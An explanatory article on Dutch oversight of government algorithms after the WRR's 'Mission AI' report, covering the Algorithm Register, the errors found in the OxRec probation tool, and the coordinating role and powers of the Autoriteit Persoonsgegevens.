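# Dutch algorithm oversight after the WRR report "Mission AI": the Algorithm Register and the coordinating role of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens

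## What did the WRR recommend in 2021, and how did the government answer?

An algorithm is a set of instructions a computer follows to turn data into a result. Dutch public bodies use algorithms to issue parking fines, flag flats that may be sublet illegally, and map where police officers should patrol. Since 2021, the Netherlands has built up a system for overseeing these algorithms. It includes the Algorithm Register, a government website that opened in December 2022, where public bodies describe the algorithms they use. Since January 2023, a directorate at the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has coordinated the supervision of algorithms and reported on their risks.

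In November 2021, the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR, from its Dutch name) published *Mission AI* (*Opgave AI* in Dutch), a report of about 500 pages on how society should integrate artificial intelligence. The WRR is an independent body that advises the government on long-term questions, and the government had requested this advice in 2018. The report's proposals included public registers of algorithms, which the government accepted, and a national coordination centre for AI, which it rejected.

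### Where the idea of a register came from

The childcare benefits scandal had made algorithms a political issue. For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay childcare benefits, which pushed many families into debt. It used a risk-scoring algorithm to help choose which claims to check. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. On 19 January, after a parliamentary inquiry into the scandal, parliament adopted a motion for a register of the algorithms government uses, their purposes and the data they draw on.

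By the time the WRR reported, Amsterdam already had its own algorithm register, Utrecht and Rotterdam had copied it, and Helsinki had one too. Amsterdam's register covered parking enforcement, reports of public nuisance, illegal subletting and crowd monitoring. For each algorithm, the city explained which data had trained it, how officials used the output and what they did about bias. In June 2021 the national government said it would look into what a register could do for transparency, and in September it listed one among the ambitions of its digital strategy for 2021–2025.

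The WRR did not invent the register, but it gave it a different rationale, based on its view of AI as a "system technology". Like the steam engine, electricity or the internal combustion engine, such a technology is used everywhere, keeps improving and leads to further inventions in other fields. Nobody in 1921 could have foreseen all the rules that cars would need. Number plates, driving tests and seat belts were introduced over decades, as problems emerged. The WRR expected the same of AI, so it thought it pointless to list the threatened values in advance. It instead proposed that government work on five long-running tasks: demystification (what is AI?), contextualisation (how will it work in practice?), engagement (who should be involved?), regulation (which rules does it need?) and positioning (where does the country stand internationally?).

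### Registers and feedback

The WRR treated the register as part of demystifying AI. It saw two unhelpful reflexes in government: a faith that technology will solve the problem at hand and, since the benefits scandal, a fear of using algorithms at all. It found similar extremes in public debate. In recommendation 2, it therefore advised the government to foster "AI literacy" among the general public, beginning with algorithm registers. Openness about the government's own use of AI would give people some facts to counter the myths.

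The WRR argued that a register has real value only if it starts a conversation between those who use AI and those affected by it. Its success depends on the quality of the information, society's capacity to use it, and what the responsible officials do once someone has found a problem. The council also wanted periodic reviews of the registers. Officials can complete a register entry on their own, but the conversation requires journalists, interest groups or citizens to read the entry and an organisation to answer them. The WRR recognised that such readers were scarce, observing elsewhere in the report that trade unions, patients' groups and tenants' associations tend to know little about the technology.

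Recommendation 6 deals with algorithms once they are in use. The WRR wanted feedback between developers and users, such as teachers or police officers, and also wanted it to include the people affected, such as the teachers' pupils or the officers' suspects. Both groups can recognise errors that the developer would miss.

Such feedback is often missing. Organisations put systems into service after a trial without evaluating whether they work, and contracts and commercial secrecy hinder feedback. Sometimes the data that would expose a mistake do not exist. For example, there are no data on how well a candidate rejected by a recruitment algorithm would have done the job. The WRR saw the benefits scandal as a case of too little feedback and too little critical reflection on a system's output. It recommended making feedback mandatory in government AI, with a standard for how to organise it. Under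 recommendation 7, it added that supervisors should do more monitoring and that their findings should inform policy and legislation.

### A coordination centre instead of an algorithm authority

The last recommendation was institutional. Many parts of government were running into questions about AI, the WRR found, and few knew how to deal with them. Some worked together, but without any fixed structure, and one audit after another had described the same fragmented landscape. The council proposed an AI coordination centre through which policy departments, supervisors and executive agencies could meet regularly and learn from each other's solutions. It gave the centre four possible functions:

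- **Platform:** help government organisations cooperate, and act as a contact point for international bodies, above all in the EU.
- **Knowledge:** keep track of AI projects inside and outside government, for instance in an annual monitor of the state of AI in the Netherlands that parliament would review each year.
- **Facilitation:** help carry out the report's other recommendations, for example by developing an "AI licence" for government employees.
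- **Positioning:** work independently but under one or more ministries, with outside knowledge coming in, perhaps from a council of experts.

The centre would have no power to make policy, at least at first. To ensure that someone acted on its findings, the WRR wanted a ministerial subcommittee, a standing group of ministers to discuss digital questions that involved several departments.

The WRR considered a separate ministry or a regulator for AI premature, though others were asking for a ministry for digitalisation or a supervisor for algorithms. It said either might prove useful later, but their added value was still unclear, they could overlap with existing bodies, and setting them up would take a great deal of time and money.

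The WRR had a more principled objection to a central "algorithm authority" that decides what is permissible. Such a body would need thorough knowledge of the rules, practices and standards in fields as different as healthcare, mobility and defence, which the WRR called a "near impossible challenge". Centralisation could also raise expectations that the body would be unable to meet. This argument is much stronger against an authority that judges every algorithm itself than against one that helps specialised supervisors work together. The WRR's own centre was meant to do something similar for government as a whole.

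The Netherlands would have to build some kind of structure in any case. As the WRR pointed out, the AI Act that the European Commission had proposed in April 2021 obliged each member state to appoint supervisory authorities. The EU adopted the regulation in 2024. It imposes heavier duties as the risk grows. It prohibits a few uses, such as live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions. Its strictest requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk because they can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as a system that helps decide who receives a public benefit. The developer of a high-risk system has to explain its capabilities and limits to the organisations that use it, and has to design it so that a person can oversee it effectively. Those organisations have to assign the oversight to someone with the competence, training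 and authority to do it.

### The cabinet's reply

The cabinet answered the WRR report eleven months later, in the *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* of 7 October 2022. It agreed that AI is a system technology and announced that it would require government organisations to keep an algorithm register. It also said it would set up an algorithm supervisor during 2023, a plan that dated from the coalition agreement of December 2021.

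An annex, the Dutch government's *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport ‘Opgave AI’*, responds to the recommendations one by one. The cabinet accepted the register and promised to make it a legal duty "eventually". Public bodies would be responsible for their own entries, which the government would bring together in one place. The register would contain at least the high-risk algorithms, and entries would cover such things as an algorithm's purpose, its expected consequences and whether its use is proportionate. The cabinet first wanted to test whether agencies could handle the work, but it asked them to publish the algorithms they had recently screened, if possible before the end of the year.

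The cabinet summarised the WRR's advice as a call for registers of *high-risk* algorithms, whereas the council had asked for a register of government AI applications without that limit. The cabinet was broader in another respect, noting that simple algorithms, which the WRR's definition of AI leaves out, can also have large consequences.

The cabinet responded less fully to the conditions that the WRR had attached to the register. It had concrete plans for the quality of information, including uniform registration. To help the public, it pointed to school curricula, a national AI course and €2 million a year for digital skills. It promised to evaluate the provisional principles for register entries within a year, but not a periodic review of whether the register works. It had no plan for what officials should do when a reader of the register finds something wrong.

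On feedback, too, the cabinet agreed with the advice but relied largely on existing or forthcoming measures. It cited the draft AI Act, under which developers of high-risk systems must inform users and users must report risks back to developers. This covers the first of the WRR's two routes but leaves out the people affected. For government algorithms, the cabinet cited a 2021 guideline that prescribes an evaluation cycle after a system goes live. Its best example was the Sociale Verzekeringsbank, the agency that pays state pensions and child benefit, which consulted citizen panels of about 250 people while developing, running and evaluating its algorithms. But this was one agency's own practice, and the WRR had asked for an obligation.

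In response to the proposal for a coordination centre, the cabinet offered the Ambtelijke Commissie Digitalisering, a committee that had started that summer. It brought together senior officials from nearly all ministries, at the level of director-general, to prepare decisions on digital policy. To support it, the ministries would meet regularly on AI, gather information from agencies, supervisors and outside parties, and keep a record of relevant research and policy. This work covers part of the centre's platform and knowledge functions. The cabinet did not offer an independent body, an annual monitor of AI for parliament or a new ministerial subcommittee. The committee would advise the existing subcommittees.

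### How parliament voted down the centre

The Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, discussed the reply in committee on 25 January 2023. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), the harshest critic was Danai van Weerdenburg of the PVV, a right-wing opposition party. She called the reply one big evasive manoeuvre and accused the cabinet of presenting an existing budget for basic computer skills as money for demystifying AI. When the D66 member Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz reminded her that a register and an algorithm supervisor had just started, she conceded that these counted as action. Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD, the largest governing party, was satisfied with the answers.

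Dekker-Abdulaziz asked when the register would become compulsory. Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, said 2024 at the earliest, because the government first had to decide which algorithms the duty would cover and align its choices with the AI Act. In the meantime, she wanted public bodies to register their high-risk algorithms first, such as those that process personal data or that agencies use for risk assessments. She used "high-risk" more loosely than the Act does, since processing personal data does not by itself make a system high-risk under the Act.

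Most of the argument was about the centre. Micky Adriaansens, the minister of economic affairs, saw no need for one because three existing arrangements already provided coordination: the committee of senior officials connected the ministries; the Dutch AI Coalition, a public-private partnership with about 500 participants, connected government with companies, researchers and civil society; and the AP's new directorate connected the supervisors. She also admitted to the Tweede Kamer that the WRR's study and the government's own plans had run in parallel and might not have been linked well enough. Van Weerdenburg replied that this patchwork was exactly what needed bringing together, and that working groups of civil servants could not replace an independent centre that anyone in society can turn to.

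Two months later, on 28 March 2023, Van Weerdenburg and Van Haga (2023) asked the government in *Motie van de leden Van Weerdenburg en Van Haga* to adopt and carry out the WRR's recommendation for a centre. The Tweede Kamer's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023), the record of that day's debate, shows that the minister shared the aim but advised against the motion. She listed the same three arrangements, but thought it wise to monitor whether they worked. Van Weerdenburg answered that she did not need an extra organisation and that existing bodies could form the centre. She wanted someone to press the ministry to act, because the ministry was setting its own pace.

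Her point about pressure is fair, but it goes further than the WRR's design. The council had proposed a centre that would fall under one or more ministries and have no authority over policy. The ministerial subcommittee and the yearly monitor, which parliament would review, would have put pressure on a minister, but the motion mentioned neither.

The Tweede Kamer rejected the motion on 4 April 2023. *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023) shows that opposition parties on both left and right supported it, including the SP, GroenLinks, the PvdA, the SGP and the PVV. The four governing parties and the opposition party FVD voted against it. D66, one of the governing parties, voted against it although its spokeswoman had asked in January for a centre of expertise on AI.

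Two of the parties that had voted the idea down soon revived it. On 18 October 2023, in *Motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Rajkowski*, Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski (2023) cited the WRR's advice on a coordination centre and listed six countries that already had a central advisory structure, including France, Germany and Belgium. They asked for an independent team of experts, by the first quarter of 2024, to follow new technologies for the government and respond to them quickly.

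### What coordination exists now

Government bodies now coordinate on AI mostly through the Netherlands' Digitalisation Strategy, a general plan for digital policy. The state secretary for the interior presented it to parliament in the Dutch government's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). Central government, provinces, municipalities, water authorities and public service providers have agreed to work together on six priorities, including AI.

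The Dutch government's *Priority 3*, a web page last updated on 3 November 2026, describes the work on AI. Government organisations can already share AI tools through a joint marketplace with a community of more than 450 professionals, and experts are validating a common framework of standards that auditors can use to check government algorithms. A government-wide AI Competence Centre most resembles the WRR's proposal, but five years after *Mission AI* it is still at the stage of an exploratory study, which should establish what expertise government needs, what it already has and what form a centre should take.

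Even if the government builds it, the competence centre will have a narrower role than the WRR intended. It is meant to pool specialist knowledge so that public bodies can use AI responsibly. The government's description of it does not include bringing supervisors and policymakers together or reporting to parliament. The closest equivalent to the annual monitor is the series of risk reports that the AP's directorate has published since July 2023.

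## How does the Algorithm Register work, and how complete is it?

Public bodies write their own entries in the Algorithm Register. An editor at a ministry, municipality or agency fills in a web form. The Algorithm Register's *Release notes* (2024) show that since October 2023 an entry has gone online as soon as the editor releases it.

Since February 2024, new entries have had to follow the Publication Standard, a fixed set of headings that became final in December 2023. Editors can still update older entries in earlier formats. The headings cover what an algorithm is for, why the organisation uses it, how people can intervene, its risks, its legal basis, the data it needs and how it works. Editors can start from templates written by software suppliers, so that each customer does not have to describe the same product from scratch. Each organisation also has its own page, where it can explain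 how it handles algorithms or why it does not publish any.

*Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026), a survey of Dutch law on automated government decisions, lists the register's three publication categories: high-risk, impactful and other. The high-risk category follows the AI Act. "Impactful" is a national addition for algorithms that fall outside the Act's high-risk class but still affect people or businesses, however simple the technique. Government policy is that organisations should register algorithms in these two categories. The third category is for any other algorithms they choose to publish.

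Organisations choose the category themselves, and their choices can be puzzling. Of the ten most recently edited entries in the Algorithm Register as of early August 2025, eight were categorised as "impactful" and two as "other". A tool that summarises governance documents was listed as "impactful". Software that uses AI to write up interrogations and hearings was listed as "other", although a mistake in an interrogation record could harm a suspect. The impact assessment was blank in six of the ten entries.

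It is unclear who would correct such problems. Members of the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament, have asked the government who will ensure that organisations fill in all the relevant fields, since some are optional. In December 2023 the government said that checking registrations could become a new task for a supervisor, and that this would be decided along with any legal duty to register.

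### One entry, field by field

Probation officers advise prosecutors and judges on suspects and offenders. They have used a tool called OxRec to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. The table summarises the 15 December 2025 version of the Algorithm Register entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* from Reclassering Nederland, one of the three Dutch probation organisations.

| Field | What the probation service entered |
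|---|---|
| Publication category | Impactful algorithms |
| Impact assessment | *Blank* |
| Status | In use |
| Begin date | April 2018 |
| Goal and impact | OxRec helps officers reach a structured judgement, which goes to the client, the prosecutor and the judge |
| Considerations | Research shows that an instrument and a professional together judge better than a professional alone |
| Human intervention | Officers compare the score with their own judgement and always make the final choice |
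| Risk management | Officers receive training, and the advisory report includes the score and an explanation |
| Legal basis | A long list of articles from criminal and data protection law |
| Elaboration on impact assessments | One sentence on a data protection impact assessment |
| Data | 13 multiple-choice questions on health, gender, age, imprisonment, previous offences, education and social environment |
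| Technical design | Weighted answers produce a probability of reoffending within one and two years; for general reoffending within two years, 30% counts as medium risk and 50% as high |
| External provider | Oxford University |

The entry is fairly informative and gives the exact cut-offs between risk categories, but it omits the weights. The probation service writes that the weights have a scientific basis and links to the journal article that contains them. The "data" field is vaguer than it looks, because OxRec also uses a person's income and a score for their neighbourhood, which the entry doesn't name. To find the questions, a reader has to follow a link to the developer's website.

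The entry is also unclear about whether a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) had been completed. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires this analysis of privacy risks for this kind of profiling. The DPIA field at the top is blank, but further down the automatic English translation reads "is carried out", which could mean finished or under way. It was probably under way, because two months later the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) informed parliament that the probation service had commissioned one.

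Even an algorithm's category can be disputed. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) considers OxRec a high-risk AI system under the AI Act. The probation service had told the inspectors that OxRec was not AI because it does not keep learning by itself, but the inspectorate pointed out that the Act does not require this.

### What the number of entries leaves out

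In December 2023, a year after its launch, the register held more than 235 algorithms. According to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), it held 1,034 descriptions in July 2025, 1,421 in April 2026 and 1,450 on 5 June 2026, when 513 organisations were affiliated. The largest monthly rise in that period was 81 descriptions, in December 2025, just before a government deadline. From January to May 2026, the register grew by 20 to 34 descriptions a month.

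These are counts of descriptions, and one algorithm can have several. OxRec appears three times, even though Reclassering Nederland states on the register's *Netherlands probation service* page that it publishes on behalf of all three probation organisations. The probation service and the prison service have each registered the same tool for matching offenders to forensic care, which the prison service owns. Some entries describe algorithms that are still in development.

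Organisations can also join the register without publishing anything. In June 2026 Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined but had published no descriptions, while Gouda and Amstelveen had not joined. Amsterdam had 69 descriptions, Utrecht 45 and The Hague 43. The small municipality of Asten had 13, while 's-Hertogenbosch, the capital of the same province, had one. Asten has probably been more diligent or has a broader idea of what to register, since it is unlikely to use thirteen times as many algorithms.

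The bigger problem is that, as Verboeket and van den Brink point out, nobody can work out from a voluntary register how many algorithms the government uses. The 1,450 descriptions could cover most of them or a small fraction. To find out, someone has to make a separate inventory and compare it with the register.

### The Court of Audit's inventory

For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 central government organisations, chosen for their impact on citizens and businesses, to list the AI systems they used or had experimented with in the previous five years. All 70 replied. The study excluded military and national security systems, as well as AI that civil servants use on their own initiative. The auditors also held interviews at 11 organisations but did not check whether the lists were correct or complete.

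The organisations reported 433 systems. Of these, 120 were in use, 167 were ongoing experiments, 141 had ended, and the status of the other five was unknown. Only 22 of the 433, or 5%, were in the Algorithm Register.

That percentage makes the register look somewhat worse than it was, because organisations did not have to register every system and the total includes many that had ended or never got past a trial. But even if all 22 registered systems were in use, they would make up only 18% of the 120 in use. The percentage is also weak evidence about the register as a whole, since the study covered only AI in central government, while most registered algorithms belong to municipalities.

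The organisations had assessed the risks of 46% of the systems. They had not assessed 28%, and it was unknown whether they had assessed the other 26%, so the Algemene Rekenkamer reported that 54% had no demonstrable risk assessment. The organisations classed 30 systems as high-risk but had not assessed the risks of a third of these. The auditors warned that organisations have an incentive to avoid the high-risk label, because systems without it do not have to meet the AI Act's strict requirements. When members of the Tweede Kamer asked about the missing assessments, the government replied that the Act would make them compulsory for high-risk systems and that instruments for other systems already existed.

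The study dates from October 2024, and later statements include no comparable percentage. In August 2025 the cabinet acknowledged that registration was still too slow to allow adequate oversight of high-risk uses, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025). In February 2026 the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid wrote that the high-risk AI systems and impactful algorithms it uses had been in the register since the end of 2025. The ministry was reporting on itself, as the organisations had done in 2024, but if its statement is correct, this is a large improvement in a field where algorithms can affect people's liberty.

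### The legal duty to register

In December 2023, more than a year after the cabinet had promised a legal duty to register, the Dutch government had still not proposed one. It said it would consider a bill for an additional national duty together with the AI Act. In the meantime, it committed to having at least all new high-risk AI systems in central government registered. National policy also set a deadline of the end of 2025 for publishing impactful AI systems, but this deadline was not set in law. In early 2026, more than three years after the promise of a legal duty, Verboeket and van den Brink still described registration as voluntary, with a duty to follow later.

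The AI Act has its own registration duty, which covers much less than the Algorithm Register. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires developers to enter most high-risk AI systems in an EU database run by the European Commission, and public bodies to register their use of such systems. This duty does not cover simple algorithms. For example, the probation service uses three scoring tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. People devised the scoring rules, so the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid does not regard the tools as AI, and the Act does not apply to them.

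The EU database also has a section for law enforcement, migration and border control that the public cannot see. If the inspectorate is right about OxRec, its EU entry would belong there, and a defendant could look it up only in the Dutch register. The two registers also differ in timing, because the Act's original timetable gives public bodies until August 2030 to make high-risk systems they already use comply with most of the requirements.

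This weakens one of the main arguments against a national duty, that it would duplicate European law. The EU database cannot replace a register of impactful algorithms. Some duplication is likely for high-risk systems, and it makes sense to use the same questions in both.

The workload is a more serious objection. Organisations told the Algemene Rekenkamer that they lacked expertise and staff for AI and that the growing burden of accountability was holding them back. A duty would add to that burden, especially for small municipalities, although supplier templates help with standard software. Agencies also cannot describe some algorithms in full without helping people evade them. The food safety authority, for example, has experimented with AI to predict fraudulent manure transports. It could publish such a system's purpose and legal basis but withhold the warning signs. The police and other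 investigators would probably need wider exceptions.

Voluntary registration leaves gaps that nobody can measure, which is an argument for making it mandatory. The AP called for a duty to register high-risk uses as early as July 2023, and the Court of Audit considers that parliament must know where government uses AI in order to steer it. A duty would make omissions illegal, but would not by itself ensure that algorithms are classified correctly. If organisations had to register only what they themselves class as high-risk or impactful, they would have one more reason to choose "other", so someone would also have to check the classification.

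### Would registration have exposed the probation errors?

On 12 February 2026 the probation service stopped using OxRec, at least temporarily, because the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid had found that the software had contained errors since its introduction in 2018. OxRec applied the formula for prisoners to people who were not in prison, and vice versa. It also gave drug abuse a weight of 0.512 instead of the published 0.571 when calculating the risk of general reoffending. Probation officers had used the tool about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

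The inspectors ran a simulation with and without these errors and several flaws in the method. For general reoffending, about 21% of cases ended up in the wrong risk category, with 14.4% rated too low and 6.7% too high. For violent reoffending, it was about 6%. The inspectors did not examine how this affected officers' advice or sentences, and the ministry says nobody can reconstruct that now. According to DutchNews' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026), probation service director Jessica Westerik could not rule out that people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely.

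OxRec was not in the register during the inquiry, which ran from January to October 2025. By then the tool had been in use for seven years and the register had been open for more than two. OxRec's entry was online by mid-December, five months after the inspectorate first warned the boards of the probation organisations.

Earlier registration would probably not have revealed the software errors. The correct formulas and weights had been public since 2019, in the journal article that the entry now links to. The mistakes were in the program code, which the inspectors examined along with its version history and design documents. The questions in the Publication Standard cover how an algorithm is meant to work, so an editor could have answered them all truthfully and fully without knowing that the software did something else. Proper software tests could have caught the errors, but the probation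 service had too few of these tests.

Registration might have helped with some of the other problems. The service had no DPIA that covered its risk algorithms, and an editor filling in the register's DPIA field would have noticed that it was missing. A more detailed entry could also have drawn attention to the data. OxRec's weights are based on data about Swedish prisoners from 2001–2009, and the tool was worse at identifying reoffenders in a Dutch test than in the original Swedish study. The entry mentions Sweden and the Dutch test, but not the age of the data or the weaker result.

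Seena Fazel, lead author of the Dutch test, disputes that OxRec "relies" on old Swedish data, telling NL Times (2026) that his team had revised and adapted the model for the Netherlands. According to the inspectorate, the developers lowered everyone's score in the same way but kept the Swedish weights.

The risk of discrimination was publicly known without any register. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned in a legal journal that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The probation service and the responsible minister rejected the criticism, and the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the service had taken no steps since then to prevent or even measure discrimination. The information was public and an expert had read it, but the WRR's other condition, that officials act when someone finds a problem, was not met.

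There is little evidence on who reads the register. The government has said that the register gives supervisors insight into risks, but the Court of Audit still had to ask organisations directly which systems they used. Members of the Eerste Kamer asked whether a public campaign would tell citizens that the register exists.

On 16 February 2026, after the pause, the Salvation Army, which runs one of the three probation organisations, updated its own Algorithm Register entry, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*. The status is now "in development" and the begin date is blank, as if the tool were new. The entry still describes how probation officers use OxRec but mentions neither the errors nor the pause, so someone with an old OxRec score in their court file would not learn from it that the score may be wrong.

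## What does the AP's algorithm directorate do, and what powers does it have?

The AP's algorithm directorate, the Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes (DCA), gathers information on the risks of algorithms and helps other supervisors work together. The DCA cannot fine an organisation or stop it from using an algorithm. The AP can do both under the GDPR, but only where an algorithm processes personal data.

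The directorate originated in the coalition agreement of 15 December 2021, a month after the WRR had argued against a central algorithm authority. The coalition parties wanted an "algorithm supervisor" to guard against discrimination, arbitrariness and a lack of transparency, and they reserved money for it at the AP. In *Inrichting algoritmetoezicht*, a study for the interior ministry, Nas and Ouburg (2022) attribute the hurry to public outcry over the benefits scandal.

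### Why the government chose a coordinator

The agreement set the supervisor's budget and decided where it would be housed, but hardly defined its tasks. Earlier, in 2019, the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners had found no legal gaps in the existing supervision of government algorithms, because whoever supervises an agency's tasks can also examine the algorithms used to carry them out. The consultancy advised against a separate supervisor for the time being.

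During 2022 the interior ministry consulted the AP, other supervisors and outside experts. Nas and Ouburg, advisers at the firm Privacy Company, worked out four options for the first year:

- strengthen cooperation between the existing supervisors, of which they counted at least 22;
- open a desk for questions, complaints and reports about algorithms;
- improve supervisors' skills, for instance through a new training programme and internships;
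- build a public website with a database of cases that Dutch supervisors had handled.

In all four, the new supervisor would coordinate and support the others but have no powers of its own over algorithms. Most of the larger ambitions needed new rules or legislation, and the government did not want to pre-empt the AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating.

The ministry presented the options to four groups of experts from supervisors, ministries, universities, companies and civil society. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2022) reported in its design letter of 22 December that the experts preferred cooperation, early warning about risks and joint explanation of the rules. Many said there could not be a single supervisor for algorithms and AI. The harm an algorithm does depends on where and how an organisation uses it, and a healthcare inspector or financial supervisor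 knows that setting better than a generalist would. None of the four options included a powerful regulator, so the experts could not have chosen one, but their reasoning closely resembles the WRR's.

The experts rejected the complaints desk because people could already complain in many places, and another desk would add to what they called the "desk jungle". They thought the database and website looked expensive and doubted that anyone needed them.

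These objections were reasonable, but both ideas had advantages that the chosen option lacks. Nas and Ouburg thought a general desk would give people easier access to justice, and the website would show which supervisors existed and what they had done. A desk would also have let the directorate receive complaints directly. Without one, it relies largely on what other supervisors and organisations pass on. The experts themselves pointed out that citizens see only the outcome of a decision and may not know that an algorithm played a part, which makes it hard to choose the right desk.

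A year later, in December 2023, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2023) announced a weaker version of the idea. The DCA would make an overview of the existing desks and examine whether citizens could find them and whether supervisors referred complaints to one another.

The design letter cites *Mission AI* five times. The ministry takes from it the term "system technology", the expectation that government's role will grow as AI becomes embedded in society, and the observation that AI cuts across sectors. The letter also cites the WRR when it describes contact with civil society and researchers, and when it promises to report risks back to the ministries that make policy, which it identifies as a WRR recommendation. However, it bases the decision against a single regulator on the expert sessions, and it does not mention the WRR's coordination centre.

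### What the directorate does with its budget

The DCA's first task is to spot risks that cut across sectors. It collects signals from supervisors, researchers and civil society groups, and publishes its analysis. Its main product is a periodic risk report, the RAN. The ministry had asked for one report by the end of 2023, but the directorate decided on two a year, in Dutch and English.

The second task is to strengthen cooperation between supervisors. In 2023 the DCA surveyed a broad group of them about the risks they saw and how they supervised algorithms. It also contributed to an existing AI working group of more than twenty inspectorates and other supervisors.

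The third is to help supervisors explain the rules in the same way. A company or municipality may have to follow several laws, each with its own supervisor. The directorate can bring their explanations together but cannot impose one. In 2023 it helped the interior ministry list and explain the legal requirements in a government handbook on using algorithms, and it advised ministries on new rules, including the AI Act. This was useful, but it was mostly advice to ministries. The interior ministry's progress report for 2023 lists no guidance that several supervisors issued together.

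The budget for these tasks started at €1 million in 2023 and was due to rise to €2 million in 2024, €3 million in 2025 and €3.6 million a year from 2026. Nas and Ouburg estimated that €1 million would pay for roughly 6.5 full-time staff. At the same rate, €3.6 million would pay for about 23, though actual staffing may differ.

Since 2023, the AP has also received a separate €2.61 million a year to supervise algorithms under the GDPR, from a government programme to improve public services after the benefits scandal. In 2023, it received more than two and a half times as much extra money for enforcement as for coordination, but by 2026 the planned coordination budget was larger.

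Nas and Ouburg warned that the first million would bring no visible improvement in supervision, because it would go mainly to knowledge and cooperation. When the ministry consulted 36 experts again in May 2023, they advised the directorate to stick to its three tasks, saying these were already ambitious for €2 million. According to the Tweede Kamer's record of an April 2024 debate, the PVV member Valize assumed that the money was sufficient but asked whether the directorate had enough people, given all the European legislation on its way.

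The directorate's position is slightly awkward. The interior ministry commissions its work and agrees its goals with the AP, while the justice ministry manages its funding. The interior ministry also runs the Algorithm Register and coordinates government policy on algorithms, so it helps set the directorate's agenda even though the directorate has to assess the results. But the AP is legally independent, and its first risk report called for a registration duty that the interior ministry had not yet proposed.

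In the design letter, the ministry suggested that the DCA might one day check whether public bodies fill in the register, follow the government's handbook and carry out human rights assessments. The DCA might also analyse the results of regular audits. A year later, none of these had become a supervisory task, and the ministry planned to study the audits in 2024.

### Two roles in one organisation

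The difference between coordination and enforcement matters most when something goes wrong, as it did at DUO, the agency that pays student grants and loans. DUO used an algorithm to detect fraud, and in June 2023 the government wrote to parliament about the disproportionate number of students with a migration background in its fraud checks. The AP took action under the GDPR and concluded in November 2024 that DUO's method had been discriminatory and therefore unlawful.

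The AP could act because the algorithm processed students' personal data. In such a case it can investigate, issue a warning, order the organisation to stop the processing, or impose a fine. In its coordinating role, it could have described the problem in a risk report, alerted other supervisors and ministries, or suggested joint guidance on fraud detection. If an algorithm harms people or businesses without processing personal data, the AP has only its coordinating role, and enforcement is up to another supervisor, if one has the power.

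Members of parliament found this division confusing. In February 2023 they asked whether the AP had *doorzettingsmacht*, the power to settle disagreements between supervisors about algorithms. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2023) replied in May that the AP did not. Each supervisor decides how to use its own powers, and the AP has the final say only on data protection law. If a hospital uses an algorithm that processes patient data, both the AP and the healthcare inspectorate may be able to act, and they have to agree on who does what. When the VVD member Rahimi asked whether the AP knew enough to test everything, the ministry answered that testing everything was not the AP's job.

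The AP's powers came up again in the April 2024 debate, when Six Dijkstra of the centrist party NSC said he would rather have a strong, well-equipped AP with real *doorzettingsmacht* (the power to push decisions through) than expensive consultants. He argued that people at the tax authority, DUO and the municipality of Rotterdam had often noticed the discrimination in time, but those responsible had ignored their warnings.

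If he is right, a directorate that can only warn will have limited effect on such organisations. Letting it overrule other supervisors would not solve that problem. An agency that ignores warnings needs a supervisor willing to use the powers it has, and the AP already has strong ones wherever personal data are involved. A deciding vote would help when two supervisors interpret the same rule differently, but it would also require the AP to overrule specialists on financial markets or medical care, which is close to what the WRR considered nearly impossible.

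Supervisors therefore settle their differences by consultation, partly through the Samenwerkingsplatform Digitale Toezichthouders (SDT), a cooperation platform for digital supervisors. Its four members are the AP, the consumer and competition authority (ACM), the financial markets authority (AFM) and the media authority. In March 2023 they announced two "chambers", one on supervising online platforms and one on explaining the rules on algorithms and AI. Supervisors outside the SDT can join the chambers' discussions. By the end of the year, the platform had a section for algorithms and AI, where supervisors could also consult at board level.

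When seven supervisors met the state secretary in March 2023, all saw the need for coordination, but some warned against too many consultative bodies. The financial supervisors and the RDI, the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, pointed out that they already had a lot of experience with algorithms. The DCA cannot require such organisations to attend its meetings or adopt a common position, so it has to persuade them that the meetings are worth their time.

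### The AI Act will give the AP new powers

The AI Act will change the AP's position much more than the creation of the DCA did. The government asked the directorate and the RDI to advise, together with the other supervisors, on who should enforce the Act in the Netherlands. The final advice, RDI's *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (November 2024), covers the division of roles, tasks and powers. It was meant as a basis for the Dutch implementing law and for the preparations supervisors had to begin before that law was ready, because the Act's deadlines were already running.

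The government took almost a year and a half to decide. In April 2026 the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026) presented a plan that adopts most of the advice and names ten supervisors. Organisations would keep their current supervisor where there is an obvious one, and the AP would supervise most of the others.

| Supervisor | Proposed responsibilities under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| AP | Nearly all prohibited practices, most transparency duties, and high-risk AI in biometrics, education, employment, public benefits, emergency services, law enforcement, migration and democratic processes |
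| RDI | Critical infrastructure and radio equipment |
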